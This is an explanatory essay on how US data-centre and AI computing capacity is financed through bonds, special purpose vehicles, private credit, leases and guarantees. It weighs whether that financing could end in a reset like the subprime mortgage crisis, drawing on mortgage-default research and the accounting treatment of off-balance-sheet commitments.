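# Whether AI financing could end in a subprime-like reset for frontier labs and hyperscalers

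## Who pays for AI computing capacity, and with whose money

Companies train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models in data centres, large buildings full of specialised chips. The biggest draw as much electricity as a city. Building data centres has become one of the largest investment programmes in American history, and since 2025 companies have borrowed a growing share of the money. Critics compare this borrowing with the subprime mortgages of the 2000s, which were home loans to people with weak credit. Required payments on those loans often jumped after a few years, and many borrowers defaulted once lenders stopped refinancing them. The critics argue that AI companies have likewise promised payments they can meet only if their revenue grows very fast or somebody keeps lending to them.

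Users pay frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, chiefly OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Anthropic (Claude). A person might pay a monthly subscription for ChatGPT, while a business might pay for the text that Claude reads and writes on its behalf. The labs buy most of their computing capacity from other companies. Some of these are hyperscalers, the five largest American builders of data centres: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle. Others are neoclouds, younger companies such as CoreWeave that borrow to buy AI chips and then rent them out. *Data Centers* (Van Nieuwerburgh, March 2026) listed Microsoft, CoreWeave and Oracle as OpenAI's long-term suppliers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's.

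The cloud companies then pay chip makers, above all Nvidia, and often also pay rent to a landlord under a lease that runs for a fixed number of years. Cloud companies pay for chips around the time they arrive, and developers pay for buildings during construction, but labs pay for the use of both over several years. Lenders help cover the difference in the meantime.

The same companies can appear at several points in the chain of AI spending. OpenAI has promised to buy capacity from Oracle, Oracle has promised to buy Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia has partnerships with OpenAI. This makes it hard to tell how much of the spending depends on user demand, a difficulty that the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) raised in November.

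### What one campus costs

*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) puts the cost of a 200-megawatt campus for training AI models at $8.2 billion. That is enough power for 150,000 to 200,000 American homes. The building costs about $2.2 billion, or $11 million per megawatt, and substations, transmission lines and the grid connection add about $0.4 billion. Computing hardware costs the other $5.6 billion, assuming that AI servers take up 70 per cent of the capacity at $40 million per megawatt. Servers with graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation, make up about 70 per cent of the hardware cost, or roughly $3.9 billion, which is nearly half the cost of the campus. Networking, storage and racks account for most of the remaining hardware cost.

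The two-thirds share depends on that 70 per cent assumption. If AI servers filled all 200 megawatts, the hardware would cost $8 billion out of $10.6 billion, or three-quarters. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a study from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, also uses three-quarters as a rule of thumb. Either way, most of the money buys equipment that ages much faster than the building around it.

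American developers have announced or planned up to 200 gigawatts of new capacity for 2026 to 2032, equivalent to a thousand 200-megawatt campuses. At $8.2 billion each, these would cost $8.2 trillion. Van Nieuwerburgh puts that at about 2.8 per cent of US economic output a year, more than the 2.4 per cent spent on railways between 1865 and 1890. Aldasoro and colleagues counted money already spent rather than plans and found a much smaller boom, about 1 per cent of output by mid-2025. That is similar to the American shale oil boom and half the size of the rise in technology investment in the 1990s. Shortages of power and chips could stop many of the planned campuses from being built.

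### From cash to borrowing

Through 2024 the big technology companies could pay for most of their construction out of operating cash flow, the cash left from customers' payments after running costs, but they no longer can. The figures below cover capital spending (buildings, chips and other equipment that lasts for years) and the bonds that hyperscalers sold. A bond is a loan split into pieces that investors can buy and resell. Meta, for example, sold $30 billion of bonds on October 30, 2025, and investors placed orders for $125 billion.

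| Year | Capital spending | Hyperscaler bond sales |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | just over $200 billion (four largest) | about $28 billion a year, on average, from 2020 to 2024 |
| 2025 | about $380 billion (all five) | about $120 billion |
| 2026 | up to about $740 billion planned (four, without Oracle) | about $229 billion by late November |

The 2024 spending figure comes from *Big tech hyperscalers will spend 700 billion on AI infrastructure this year* (Goldman, 2026). The 2025 figures and the earlier bond average come from *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*, a Chicago Booth article by the finance lecturer Stefan Hepp. *An AI debt wave meets uneven balance-sheet risk* (Eufinger and Sakasai, 2026) gives a slightly different total for 2025 bonds, $109 billion. The turn to debt was sudden, with about $90 billion of that total issued in the last four months of the year.

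Many headlines put 2026 spending at $828 billion. In *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reached this figure by adding up the plans that companies gave with their October results. Amazon expected to spend $220 billion and Microsoft about $170 billion. The upper limits were $205 billion for Alphabet, $145 billion for Meta, and $88 billion for SpaceX, the rocket company that now includes the AI lab xAI. The total excludes Oracle. Without SpaceX it is $740 billion, roughly the price of ninety 200-megawatt campuses, though some of the money goes on things other than AI. At the start of 2025, forecasters had expected the five hyperscalers to spend only $296 billion in 2026, according to Eufinger and Sakasai.

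AI spending is straining some companies' cash more than others'. In May 2026 Eufinger and Sakasai reported that the hyperscalers as a group were on course to put almost all of their operating cash flow into capital spending. Oracle's projected spending was about twice its cash flow, Amazon's was somewhat above it, Alphabet's and Meta's were slightly below it, and only Microsoft's was well below it. By the third quarter Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and SpaceX all had negative free cash flow, meaning that they spent more on buildings and equipment than their operations brought in. *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge* (Moltzen 2026) calculates from Amazon's results that its operations produced $42.4 billion in the quarter, while it spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment. Microsoft, which generated almost $183 billion from operations in its latest fiscal year, was the exception.

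It was also the only hyperscaler to sell no bonds in 2026, according to *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (2026) by Matt Brill, who runs bond portfolios at the asset manager Invesco. By his count, Amazon had sold about $99 billion in dollars and foreign currencies by late November, Alphabet about $80 billion, and Meta and Oracle $25 billion each. These add up to about $229 billion, near the bottom of the $228 billion to $296 billion range in EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026).

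Some published totals are much larger because they count more borrowers. The US Federal Reserve found that debt sales linked to advanced computing had passed $680 billion by October 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*). These borrowers accounted for about 31 per cent of the year's investment-grade debt from companies outside finance, up from less than 6 per cent in 2023. "Investment-grade" refers to credit ratings, which agencies such as S&P give borrowers based on how likely they are to repay. In February 2026, S&P rated Microsoft AAA, its top rating; Oracle BBB, one step above the lowest investment-grade rating; and CoreWeave B+, well below investment grade. Borrowers with lower ratings pay higher interest, and many insurers and pension funds hold little or no debt rated below investment grade.

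The strongest companies' borrowing is not yet alarming. Brill says hyperscalers' debt has grown by $365 billion since the end of 2024, while their yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation have grown by $323 billion. That is a little over a dollar of new debt for each new dollar of yearly earnings, which is modest by corporate standards. However, this measure makes companies that buy a lot of chips look stronger than they are, because it leaves out depreciation, the charge for equipment wearing out, and these companies have just bought hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of equipment that wears out quickly. Invesco expects the group's free cash flow to bottom out at about minus $200 billion in 2027 and turn positive again by 2029. Brill buys this kind of debt for a living and may have reason to be hopeful, but he also says plainly that the main risk is building ahead of demand.

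### Borrowing through other companies

Bonds are the more visible source of money for data centres, but a good deal also comes through special purpose vehicles (SPVs), companies that own one project, borrow against it, and are legally separate from the firms that set them up. The best-known case is Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, which Meta began building as sole owner. In October 2025 it sold 80 per cent of the project to Blue Owl, an investment firm, for about $2.5 billion, and the new joint venture, Beignet, borrowed $27 billion through SPVs. Meta has signed leases that start in 2029, when the campus should open, and its rent will repay the lenders.

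This allows much higher leverage, the share of an asset's price that debt covers. Hyperion's leverage is about 90 per cent, while Meta's own was 25 per cent at the end of 2025, based on the book value of its equity. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that 70 to 80 per cent is common for data-centre buildings and their power supply. Hyperscalers have tended to pay for chips with their own cash and let outside lenders fund the property, so a cloud company can report modest debt while the buildings it uses are very heavily indebted.

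Meta pays extra for this arrangement. S&P rated Beignet's debt one step below Meta's own, yet the interest rate was 6.58 per cent, at least a percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid on ordinary bonds. The difference will cost Meta more than $5 billion in rent over the life of the debt. Investors evidently thought the bonds a good deal, since the price soon rose from 100 to 110 cents on the dollar. In return, Meta keeps the $27 billion out of its reported debt. The Federal Reserve counts more than $3 trillion in commitments of this general kind across seven large technology companies, though that figure is not directly comparable with debt.

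Private credit, meaning loans from investment funds and insurers instead of banks or public bond markets, fills many of the remaining funding gaps. A pension fund might put money into a credit fund, which lends it to a developer building a data centre and keeps the loan until it falls due. Aldasoro and colleagues found that private credit funds had more than $200 billion in outstanding loans to AI-related companies, up from almost nothing a decade or so earlier. The average loan was $169 million and ran for 4.7 years.

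Aldasoro and colleagues also found that AI-related borrowers paid 6.2 percentage points above the benchmark interest rate, while other borrowers paid 6.1. Lenders were therefore treating AI as an ordinary risk while shareholders valued AI companies as if they would earn extraordinary profits. They concluded that either lenders were charging too little or shareholders were expecting too much. It also seems possible that a very wide range of outcomes justifies both the high share prices and the ordinary loan terms, because a lender never receives more than the agreed interest, however well the borrower does. Lenders would still be exposed to the bad outcomes in that range.

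Hepp puts hyperscaler bonds at about $520 billion, loans to particular data-centre projects at about $250 billion, and private credit at about $200 billion. The private credit figure is an estimate because nobody can observe the whole market. Securities backed by payments from infrastructure and other assets add $60 billion. Neoclouds have borrowed about $35 billion against their chips and other assets, so if a borrower stops paying, the lender can take the chips and sell them. These five sources total a little over $1 trillion.

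Forecasts of this mix have quickly become outdated. In August 2025, Morgan Stanley, an investment bank, predicted that corporate bonds would supply about $200 billion of the funding for hyperscalers' computing needs from 2025 to 2028, and private credit about $800 billion. The five hyperscalers sold roughly $350 billion of bonds in less than two years of that period, though not all of the money paid for data centres.

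### How labs rent other companies' credit

As of March 2026 neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had a public credit rating. Van Nieuwerburgh judges that such firms could not support the financing of large data centres on their own. A developer borrowing for twenty years has to show the lender a tenant who will still be paying rent in year fifteen, and a young company that depends on one fast-moving technology is a poor candidate. Microsoft is a much stronger tenant because its software and cloud businesses would survive a bad decade for AI.

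The hyperscaler signs the lease or borrows in its own name, and the lab signs a contract with the hyperscaler. The lender then depends on Microsoft or Amazon instead of the lab. Van Nieuwerburgh describes this as labs "renting" the balance sheets of stronger companies, and the saving can be large. Meta's 30-year bond in October 2025 paid 0.98 percentage points more than US government debt, which is just under $10 million a year for each billion dollars borrowed. Private loans to AI-related companies typically pay 6.2 points above their benchmark, or about $62 million a year per billion. The comparison is only a rough guide, because the two benchmarks differ and the private borrowers are mostly much smaller companies.

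The risk of the lab failing has moved to the cloud company, which must keep paying its landlord and bondholders whether or not the lab pays its bill. How much that matters depends on the cloud company. Microsoft could absorb a large customer's default out of its other businesses. Oracle has a much lower credit rating and spends far more cash than it earns. Neoclouds are weaker still, and Van Nieuwerburgh calls them and AI cloud companies the weakest link in the credit chain. Of the six on the February list, only CoreWeave had a credit rating.

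A lab can also rely on a chipmaker's credit. In June 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone set up a special-purpose vehicle (SPV) to raise $35 billion for Anthropic's computing capacity. The SPV buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic, whose rent repays the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the SPV sells the chips, and Broadcom, which makes them, has promised to cover any shortfall. With that promise, the senior lenders, who are repaid first, accepted an interest rate close to what Broadcom pays on its own debt.

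## What a subprime reset was, and what the comparison claims

Data-centre lenders want a strong tenant or guarantor because a young AI lab cannot support a twenty-year loan by itself. Subprime mortgage lenders in the 2000s had a similar problem. Their borrowers had poor credit records, often no savings for a down payment, and no strong guarantor, so the lenders relied on the value of the house. They set terms the borrower could manage for two or three years and expected the house to be worth enough by then to support a new loan.

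### One loan in numbers

Most subprime mortgages were 2/28s or the similar 3/27s. A 2/28 is a 30-year loan with a fixed interest rate for the first two years and a variable rate for the other 28. The "reset" is the switch from the fixed rate to the variable one. The *Interagency Statement on Subprime Mortgage Lending*, which the Federal Reserve and other American bank regulators issued in July 2007, gives the example of a household that earns $42,000 a year and borrows $200,000.

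| | First two years | After the reset |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rate | 7 per cent | 11.5 per cent |
| Monthly loan payment | $1,331 | $1,956 |
| Monthly total with $200 for taxes and insurance | $1,531 | $2,156 |
| Share of income before tax | 44 per cent | 62 per cent |

The new rate adds a fixed margin of 6 percentage points to a benchmark, the rate at which banks lent to each other (5.5 per cent at the time). The household must pay 41 per cent more each month, or an extra $7,500 a year, even though the benchmark is the same as when it took out the loan and the economy has not worsened. Sometimes the rise came in steps. The Federal Register's *Illustrations of Consumer Information for Hybrid Adjustable Rate Mortgage Products* (2008) assumed that the first adjustment could not exceed 3 percentage points. With that limit, the rate would first go to 10 per cent, for a loan payment of about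 $1,740, and rise further at later adjustments.

Very few households can spend 62 per cent of their income on housing, so the plan was to refinance before the reset. But early mortgage payments go almost entirely on interest, so after two years this household would still owe about $195,800 of its $200,000 loan. Its chances of a new loan therefore depended on the price of the house. Suppose the house also cost $200,000. If its price rose 10 per cent a year, it would be worth $242,000 after two years, and the debt would be 81 per cent of its value, which many lenders would accept. If the price fell to $180,000, the household would owe nearly $16,000 more than the house was worth, and the house would not cover a new loan for the full debt.

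### Why the loans depended on rising house prices

In *The Panic of 2007*, the economist Gary Gorton (2008) argued that lenders had built this dependence into the loans. A lender can raise the interest rate to cover expected defaults, but a higher rate makes the loan harder to repay and so causes more defaults, and for some borrowers no rate works. A loan that effectively ends after two years gets around this by letting the lender decide, in effect, whether the borrower defaults. If the house's price has risen by then, the lender offers a new loan. If it has fallen, the lender refuses, the borrower defaults, and the lender takes the house.

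Gorton's model of this is short. Call the lender's expected profit on the first loan E(L1) and on the second loan E(L2), and let γ be the probability that house prices rise. Since the lender makes the second loan only if prices rise, the expected profit from the whole arrangement is

E(L1) + γE(L2).

The lender's expected profit can be positive even if the first loan loses money. If the first loan loses $4,000 on average and the second earns $6,000, the lending is profitable on average whenever the chance of rising prices is above two-thirds. A lender would therefore make the loan if it put that chance at 90 per cent, but not if it put it at 50 per cent. This assumes that the borrower returns to the same lender, which Gorton believed was usual, though he had no hard evidence for it.

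For several years the loans worked as their designers had hoped. Between 1998 and 2006 borrowers refinanced at least half of subprime mortgages within five years, and up to 80 per cent of some types. But in more than half of subprime refinancings the owner also took out cash against the higher price of the house. This used up some of the equity that was supposed to make the next loan safer, so the next refinancing needed another price rise.

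### Whether the resets caused the defaults

The evidence is mostly against the popular account of the crisis, which is that payments jumped and people could not pay, even though the numbers above make it sound obvious.

*Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (Foote, Gerardi and Willen, 2012) compares 2/28 loans made in three years. Loans made in January 2005 had the largest rate increase, from 7.5 to 11.4 per cent, but missed payments did not increase when it took effect. The rate on loans made in January 2006 rose only from 8.5 to 9.9 per cent, yet these borrowers did worse. Loans made in January 2007 did worst, although their rates never rose. By January 2009 the benchmark had fallen so far that the formula gave a rate below the original, and the typical contract did not allow a cut.

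They also found that, among mortgages of every kind that ended in foreclosure (when the lender takes the house) between 2007 and 2010, only 12 per cent of borrowers were paying more when they first fell behind than when they took out the loan, and 84 per cent were paying the same. Fixed payments could therefore have prevented at most 12 per cent of these foreclosures, and probably fewer, since fixed-rate borrowers defaulted too. Among subprime loans made from 2005 to 2007, 48 per cent of fixed-rate loans fell at least 90 days behind, compared with 53 per cent of adjustable-rate loans.

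Foote and colleagues blame the fall in house prices, which almost nobody on either side of these loans had expected. A falling price does not raise the monthly payment, but it makes default harder to avoid when the owner can no longer pay. An owner who loses a job can sell the house and repay the loan, or refinance, as long as the house is worth more than the debt. Once it is worth less, the owner can do neither without extra cash.

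Mayer, Pence and Sherlund (2008), in *The Rise in Mortgage Defaults*, likewise mainly blamed falling house prices and careless lending, and found that low introductory rates were not a significant cause up to mid-2008. They report that subprime lenders made 1.1 million loans in 2003 and 1.9 million in 2005, but that lending to risky borrowers fell steeply in the first half of 2007 and almost ceased for most of 2008. People who borrowed in January 2006 therefore reached their reset just as the lenders they had counted on were disappearing.

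So the reset date mattered mainly as the date by which a borrower needed a lender. The value of the house and lenders' willingness to lend mattered more than the size of the step-up. For AI this suggests watching what chips and data centres would sell for, and whether lenders are still lending, more closely than the payment schedule, though I would not push the lesson too far.

The mortgage data contain few cases of large payment increases after refinancing became unavailable, because falling benchmark rates had shrunk the resets by then. Critics of AI finance fear that combination, and AI companies' payments may rise by far more than 41 per cent.

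### The AI comparison as five premises

The comparison is easier to test as an explicit argument. For AI finance to end the way subprime lending did, these five things would have to be true:

1. AI companies have promised payments that step up on a schedule already set.
2. They can make those payments only if revenue grows very fast or somebody keeps supplying new money.
3. The new money can stop.
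4. When it stops, the collateral and guarantees behind the loans cover less than the debt.
5. The losses sit with holders who must then sell other assets or stop lending.

Each has a counterpart in AI finance. Payments step up because each new campus adds rent, as Hyperion will for Meta in 2029, and because many compute contracts are take-or-pay, meaning the customer owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity. Labs raise new money through share sales and loans, and hyperscalers mostly through bonds. The collateral is chips and buildings, and the guarantors are companies such as Broadcom. In 2008 the slump that led to claims on mortgage bond insurers also weakened the insurers, and an AI chipmaker acting as a guarantor could have the same trouble.

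A bust could stop at several points. If labs can pay their bills out of revenue, the later steps don't follow. If investors abandon a lab but its chips still sell for more than its debt, the lab fails and its lenders get their money back. If the chips sell for less, but the loss falls on a pension fund that doesn't have to sell assets, the fund has a bad year and the losses probably spread no further.

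Multiplying the probabilities of the premises would be misleading, because the premises are not independent. Doubt about the demand for AI would slow revenue, frighten investors and cut the price of used chips all at once. Five independent premises at 50 per cent each would have about a 3 per cent chance of all being true, but if a single event made all five true together, that chance would be close to the chance of the event.

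### How a reset differs from other busts

People use "bubble" for several kinds of trouble, and AI could have one without the others.

| Kind of bust | What goes wrong | Who loses first |
|---|---|---|
| Share-price crash | Investors expect lower profits and sell | Shareholders |
| Capacity glut | Companies build more than customers will pay for | Owners of the capacity |
| Reset | Required payments rise and the payer can neither earn enough nor refinance | The payer, then its lenders |
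| Bank run | Short-term lenders all want their money back at once | Institutions that borrowed for days or weeks to buy long-lasting assets |

A share-price crash has arguably already begun. Schmedders (2026), in *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis*, reports that companies supplying the AI boom lost $4.2 trillion of market value between June and mid-November 2026. These losses didn't change any lab's computing bill, but a crash makes it harder to pay bills by selling shares, which matters a lot to companies that spend more than they earn.

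Schmedders, a finance professor, is more worried about lenders. He argues that many apparently separate investments depend on the same few customers. For example, S&P gave Meta a negative outlook and, at the same time, gave one to the vehicles financing Meta's campuses in Louisiana and El Paso. If one large customer cut its spending plans, several investments could lose value together, and lenders might then refuse to refinance other projects, even if nobody had defaulted.

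A glut can happen without debt, as when a company builds too many data centres with its own cash and earns poor returns. Telecom companies had a debt-financed glut after 2000. With take-or-pay contracts, a glut first hurts the customer, which must keep paying for capacity it could now rent for less elsewhere. The data centre's owner and lenders are hurt when the contract ends or the customer fails.

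According to Gorton, the bank run turned subprime losses into a financial crisis. Large banks' off-balance-sheet investment vehicles had bought mortgage securities with short-term loans, and in 2007 their lenders declined to renew the loans. A new price index had started to show the lenders that subprime bonds were losing value, but they could not tell which vehicles held the losses, so they pulled back from all of them. In December 2007 Citigroup said it would bring $49 billion of such vehicles' assets onto its own balance sheet. Gorton thought that without that chain of events there would have been many foreclosures but no systemic banking crisis.

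AI's lenders have mostly lent for longer, typically for several years and, for some Meta bonds, thirty. They can refuse to lend again but cannot demand early repayment unless the borrower breaks the loan's terms. An AI credit bust therefore seems more likely to begin with failed refinancing than with a run, although a run could still start at a fund or bank that relied on short-term borrowing.

### Who draws the comparison, and who rejects it

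Ed Zitron, a technology writer and harsh critic of the AI industry, makes the fullest version of the comparison. In July 2026, in his newsletter Where's Your Ed At, he called data-centre SPVs the AI bubble's version of the securities that banks built out of mortgage bonds. The phrase "subprime data center crisis" had reached the trade press by July 23, in *'Subprime data center crisis' could threaten the global economy* (Udinmwen, 2026).

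Zitron's main reason is that the vehicles repay their debt from what customers pay for computing, and he thinks there are far too few customers. He estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic, which both depend on investors' money, take up at least 70 per cent of the AI computing capacity at Microsoft, Google and Amazon. He also estimates that customers worldwide spend $100 billion to $120 billion a year on AI computing, while the data centres now in planning would need $1.68 trillion, or 14 to 17 times as much.

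The ratio is not very informative, because it compares one year's spending with campuses that will take many years to build, and some will never be built. Zitron also makes a narrower calculation that covers only the chips Nvidia expected to sell by the end of 2027. He says these would need $435 billion a year, though his own inputs give about $360 billion. Either figure is three to four times current spending. That gap is large, but a few years of very fast growth could close it.

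He wrongly blames the mortgage defaults on expiring introductory rates. The mistake does limited damage to his argument, because an indebted data centre needs paying customers soon after it opens, even if its loan payments never step up. He is describing a glut of capacity financed by debt. He concedes that AI debt lacks the derivatives (side bets on the same mortgages) that multiplied losses in 2008, but he thinks the loans are so large that ten or fifteen failures could start a panic. For lenders to lose 80 per cent or more of their money, as he predicts, most AI data centres would have to stand unused and old chips would have to sell for almost nothing. He gives reasons to expect low chip prices, but not prices that low across the whole market.

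*How the Biggest Financial Crisis Bond Villain Masterminded the AI Bubble* (Tkacik, 2026) links the subprime crisis to AI financing through Magnetar, an investment firm that assembled about $40 billion of subprime bonds and bet against them. Magnetar later became one of CoreWeave's main lenders. The overlap is striking, but it is weak evidence about whether CoreWeave can repay.

Bespoke, an investment research firm, rejected the comparison in late 2025, mainly because there was too little debt. Its *Tracking Data Center Debt* counted 26 sales of securities backed by data centres that year, worth $17.5 billion, about a hundredth of what companies with investment-grade ratings had borrowed through bonds. The loans behind the securities averaged slightly more than half the value of the assets, so the assets could lose almost half their value before lenders lost anything. Subprime mortgages made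 in 2006 averaged 87 per cent of the value of the house, according to figures Gorton reproduces, so a 13 per cent fall in the house's value was enough to remove that protection.

On that measure Hyperion, at about 90 per cent, looks more like the mortgages than like Bespoke's securities, although it is backed by Meta's promises and subprime households had no such company behind them. Bespoke cited the Hyperion deal as a sign of risk because it was so complex.

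Bespoke's argument about size is also weaker than it was in 2025. Bespoke saw no sustained borrowing binge in the investment-grade bond market then, and thought a debt crisis unlikely without years more of extreme, debt-funded investment. Since then, hyperscalers have nearly doubled their yearly bond sales, and borrowers linked to advanced computing have come to account for almost a third of new investment-grade debt from companies outside finance. A borrowing binge is now fairly easy to see, although only one year has passed and AI's share of all outstanding debt is smaller than its share of new debt.

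The European Central Bank (ECB) takes a position between the two. In November 2026 it wrote that the shift to debt "invokes historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles". Lichtenberg (2026), in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*, reports the similarities the ECB listed: debt-like promises that do not appear as debt, revenue that loops back to whoever financed it, credit ratings that bond investors may doubt, loans that outlast the equipment they paid for, and heavy borrowing outside the banks. The list does not include a scheduled jump in payments. The ECB's bad case is also slower than a reset. If earnings disappoint, companies would gradually have to record the debt behind the AI buildout on their balance sheets, and their credit ratings would worsen as they did.

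## Which obligations count as debt

Debt-like obligations that do not appear as debt came first on the ECB's list, and they are hard to measure. A subprime household had one large obligation, which everybody agreed was debt. The hyperscalers have sold bonds, but they have also signed leases on buildings that do not exist yet, ordered chips years in advance and guaranteed other companies' rent. Most of these companies look lightly indebted if only the bonds count, but the total they have promised is more than $3 trillion when the other obligations are included.

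To decide whether an obligation counts as debt, it helps to ask whether the payment is fixed, whether the company can get out of it, and what getting out would cost. A bond is the clearest case of debt because the dates and amounts are fixed and the borrower can get out only by repaying or defaulting. A cloud subscription that the customer can cancel next month is not debt. Most AI commitments fall between these two.

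| Obligation | Is the payment fixed? | What does escape cost? | How US rules treat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bond | Yes | Full repayment, or default | A liability from the day of sale |
| Commenced lease | Yes, for the agreed term | Usually the remaining rent | A liability, at the discounted value of the rent |
| Uncommenced lease | Yes, once the landlord delivers | Usually the full rent, or nothing if the landlord fails to deliver | A footnote, at the plain sum of the rent |
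| Take-or-pay compute contract | Yes, up to a minimum | The minimum payment | A footnote, with each bill becoming a cost as the provider delivers |
| Chip order | Often, though price and volume may vary | Anything from nothing to the full price | A footnote until the chips arrive |
| Guarantee | No, it depends on a default or on an asset's price | The guarantor cannot simply withdraw | Fair value at the start; if part of a lease, nothing until a payout is probable |

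### How the accounting works

A lease "commences" on the day the landlord hands over a usable building. If a company signs in 2026 for a data hall that opens in 2029, the lease does not appear on its balance sheet until 2029. Until then, hyperscalers disclose these commitments in footnotes, which Sean (2026) locates for each company in *Leases Not Yet Commenced*, an explainer on the investment site Second Order. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) compares the commitments to a family's agreement to rent a holiday house for the next five summers, which the family has to pay for but would not list beside its mortgage.

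The footnote and the balance sheet also measure rent differently. Suppose a company agrees to pay $100 million a year for twenty years. The footnote shows the full $2 billion. When the lease begins, the balance sheet records the present value of those payments, which is about $1.25 billion at an interest rate of 5 per cent. At the end of 2025, Meta had $33.5 billion of rent still to pay on ordinary leases that had already begun, which its balance sheet recorded as $25.2 billion.

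David Gonzales, an accounting analyst at the rating agency Moody's, does not think the companies are hiding anything by keeping these obligations off their balance sheets. He told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Moody's flags $662 billion risk at the heart of the data center*, that they "have not yet received the services to trigger this liability" but will. This seems right for an ordinary lease, since a tenant owes no rent if the landlord never finishes the building, and the footnotes disclose the commitment publicly. But anyone who looks only at the balance sheet will learn of these obligations several years late.

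Contracts for computing capacity can stay off the customer's balance sheet permanently. Under US accounting rules, a contract counts as a lease if the customer controls particular equipment. If the provider can choose which machines to use, the contract is for a service, and the customer records each bill as it comes. A take-or-pay customer may owe the same fixed sum under either kind of contract.

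Meta's commitments show how much contract terms matter. At the end of September 2026, it had $454.5 billion of non-cancellable contracts, mostly for cloud capacity from other companies, servers, network equipment and energy for data centres. Sean (2026), in *Purchase Commitments, Explained*, notes that Meta left out up to $14.7 billion of other cloud capacity because it owes less if the provider sells that capacity to another customer. Meta can get out of such a contract cheaply if other customers want the capacity, but it would probably have to pay in a glut.

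Chip orders are less like debt than leases are, because the buyer gets chips it can use or resell. It could lose the difference between the agreed price and the chips' value on delivery. That difference could be large in a bust, but it is smaller than the full price of the order. Some orders are also easy to cancel, and Amazon's total excludes routine orders of this kind.

Guarantees normally enter the accounts at fair value, which is roughly what a stranger would charge to take on the promise. If a company guarantees $10 billion and has a 2 per cent chance of losing half of it to a default, the expected loss is only $100 million. Alphabet's 2025 note on *Commitments and Contingencies* shows that it had guaranteed up to $5.7 billion of equipment purchases for its power suppliers and judged the fair value too small to matter. Its guarantees of other companies' data-centre rent have grown much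 faster, from $16.9 billion in December 2025 to $48.0 billion at the end of September 2026 (Sean, 2026, *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B*). If one of those tenants defaults, Alphabet pays the rent and takes over the space.

A fair value near zero can be a good estimate for a single guarantee, but it is a poor guide to losses if many tenants fail in the same year. A tenant with a 2 per cent chance of failing in ordinary times may have a 30 per cent chance in an AI slump.

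### Hyperion, step by step

The financing of Meta's Hyperion campus, which combines a lease, a guarantee and a special purpose vehicle, is the best-documented test of which obligations count as debt. Beignet, the joint venture with Blue Owl in which Meta kept a 20 per cent stake, owes $27 billion.

The bonds mature in 2049, so the lenders wanted twenty years of dependable rent. But Meta wanted to be able to leave much sooner, since it cannot know in 2026 what kind of data centre it will need in 2041. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, a series of short leases and a guarantee gave each side most of what it wanted.

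Meta's first leases start in 2029, last four years and cost $12.3 billion in total, or about $3.1 billion a year. Meta can then renew every four years until 2049, and at each renewal date it can give up all or part of the campus. Any building it gives up goes up for sale. Meta has also provided a residual value guarantee, a promise to pay any shortfall between the property's value and an agreed threshold during the first sixteen years of operation. The thresholds for the whole campus start at about $28 billion and fall over time.

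Suppose Meta left the whole campus in 2033 and the threshold had fallen to $25 billion by then (the real schedule may differ). Meta would pay nothing if the campus was worth $26 billion, but $10 billion if it was worth $15 billion. Staying another four years at the same rent would cost $12.3 billion, and Meta would have the use of the buildings. So in a bad market, leaving would cost nearly as much as staying, and Meta would probably leave only if it had no use for the campus.

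Schmedders cites Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate that the venture has $1.12 of cash available for every $1 it owes on its debt, so its income could fall by about 11 per cent before it could no longer pay. That margin would be alarming for a hotel or an office block with many tenants, but it matters little for Hyperion as long as Meta, its only tenant, renews. Meta pays a fixed rent, and its operations produced $32.2 billion of cash in the first quarter of 2026, according to the data site OpenCapital. If Meta gave up a third of the campus, the venture would depend on the guarantee almost at once.

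The bondholders are in effect lending to Meta. When S&P rated the bonds, it considered the deal fairly risky in itself but judged that Meta's backing reduced the risk, The Information reported. Meta has since used a similar arrangement for a campus in El Paso, Texas. Meta again owns 20 per cent, funds run by BlackRock own the rest, and a vehicle called Sopaipilla has sold about $12.5 billion of bonds.

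### Whether a lease with a paid exit is a debt

Under accounting rules, rent for a possible lease renewal and payouts on a residual value guarantee do not count as debt until they are likely enough. Moody's (2026) explains the two tests in *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk*. A company counts the rent for a renewal period only if it is "reasonably certain" to renew, which Moody's takes to mean a chance above 70 per cent. It records a payout on a residual value guarantee only if the payout is "probable", which first requires that the lease is likely to end.

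Suppose Meta sees a 60 per cent chance that it will renew in 2033. That is below 70 per cent, so the later rent doesn't count. The guarantee doesn't count either, because a 40 per cent chance of leaving is too low to make a payout probable. Yet Meta will certainly either renew or leave. At the end of 2025, it disclosed the $12.3 billion of initial rent and the $28 billion of thresholds in its notes, judged a payout not probable, and recorded no liability.

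Moody's does not accuse the companies of bending the rules. Data-centre chips last four to six years, so renewing a lease in 2033 would also mean buying a new generation of chips, which is a far bigger decision than the lease. A company can honestly be unsure seven years ahead whether it will renew.

Van Nieuwerburgh is more critical. He calls the treatment a form of regulatory arbitrage because Meta is certain to incur one of the two liabilities but reports neither, so its reported leverage understates its real commitments. Investors value Meta like a fast-growing software company, and he thinks keeping that valuation is worth far more to Meta than the extra interest it pays through Hyperion's rent.

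His claim that one of the liabilities is certain goes slightly too far, because Meta could also leave when the campus is worth more than the threshold and owe nothing. According to the bond-market magazine IFR, S&P adds nothing to its figure for Meta's debt for the guarantee, because an outside appraisal put the campus well above the threshold. S&P said it would keep monitoring this and might change its mind, whatever the accounts showed. Moody's also says it may add to its figure for Meta's debt once it has a clearer idea of the likely payments.

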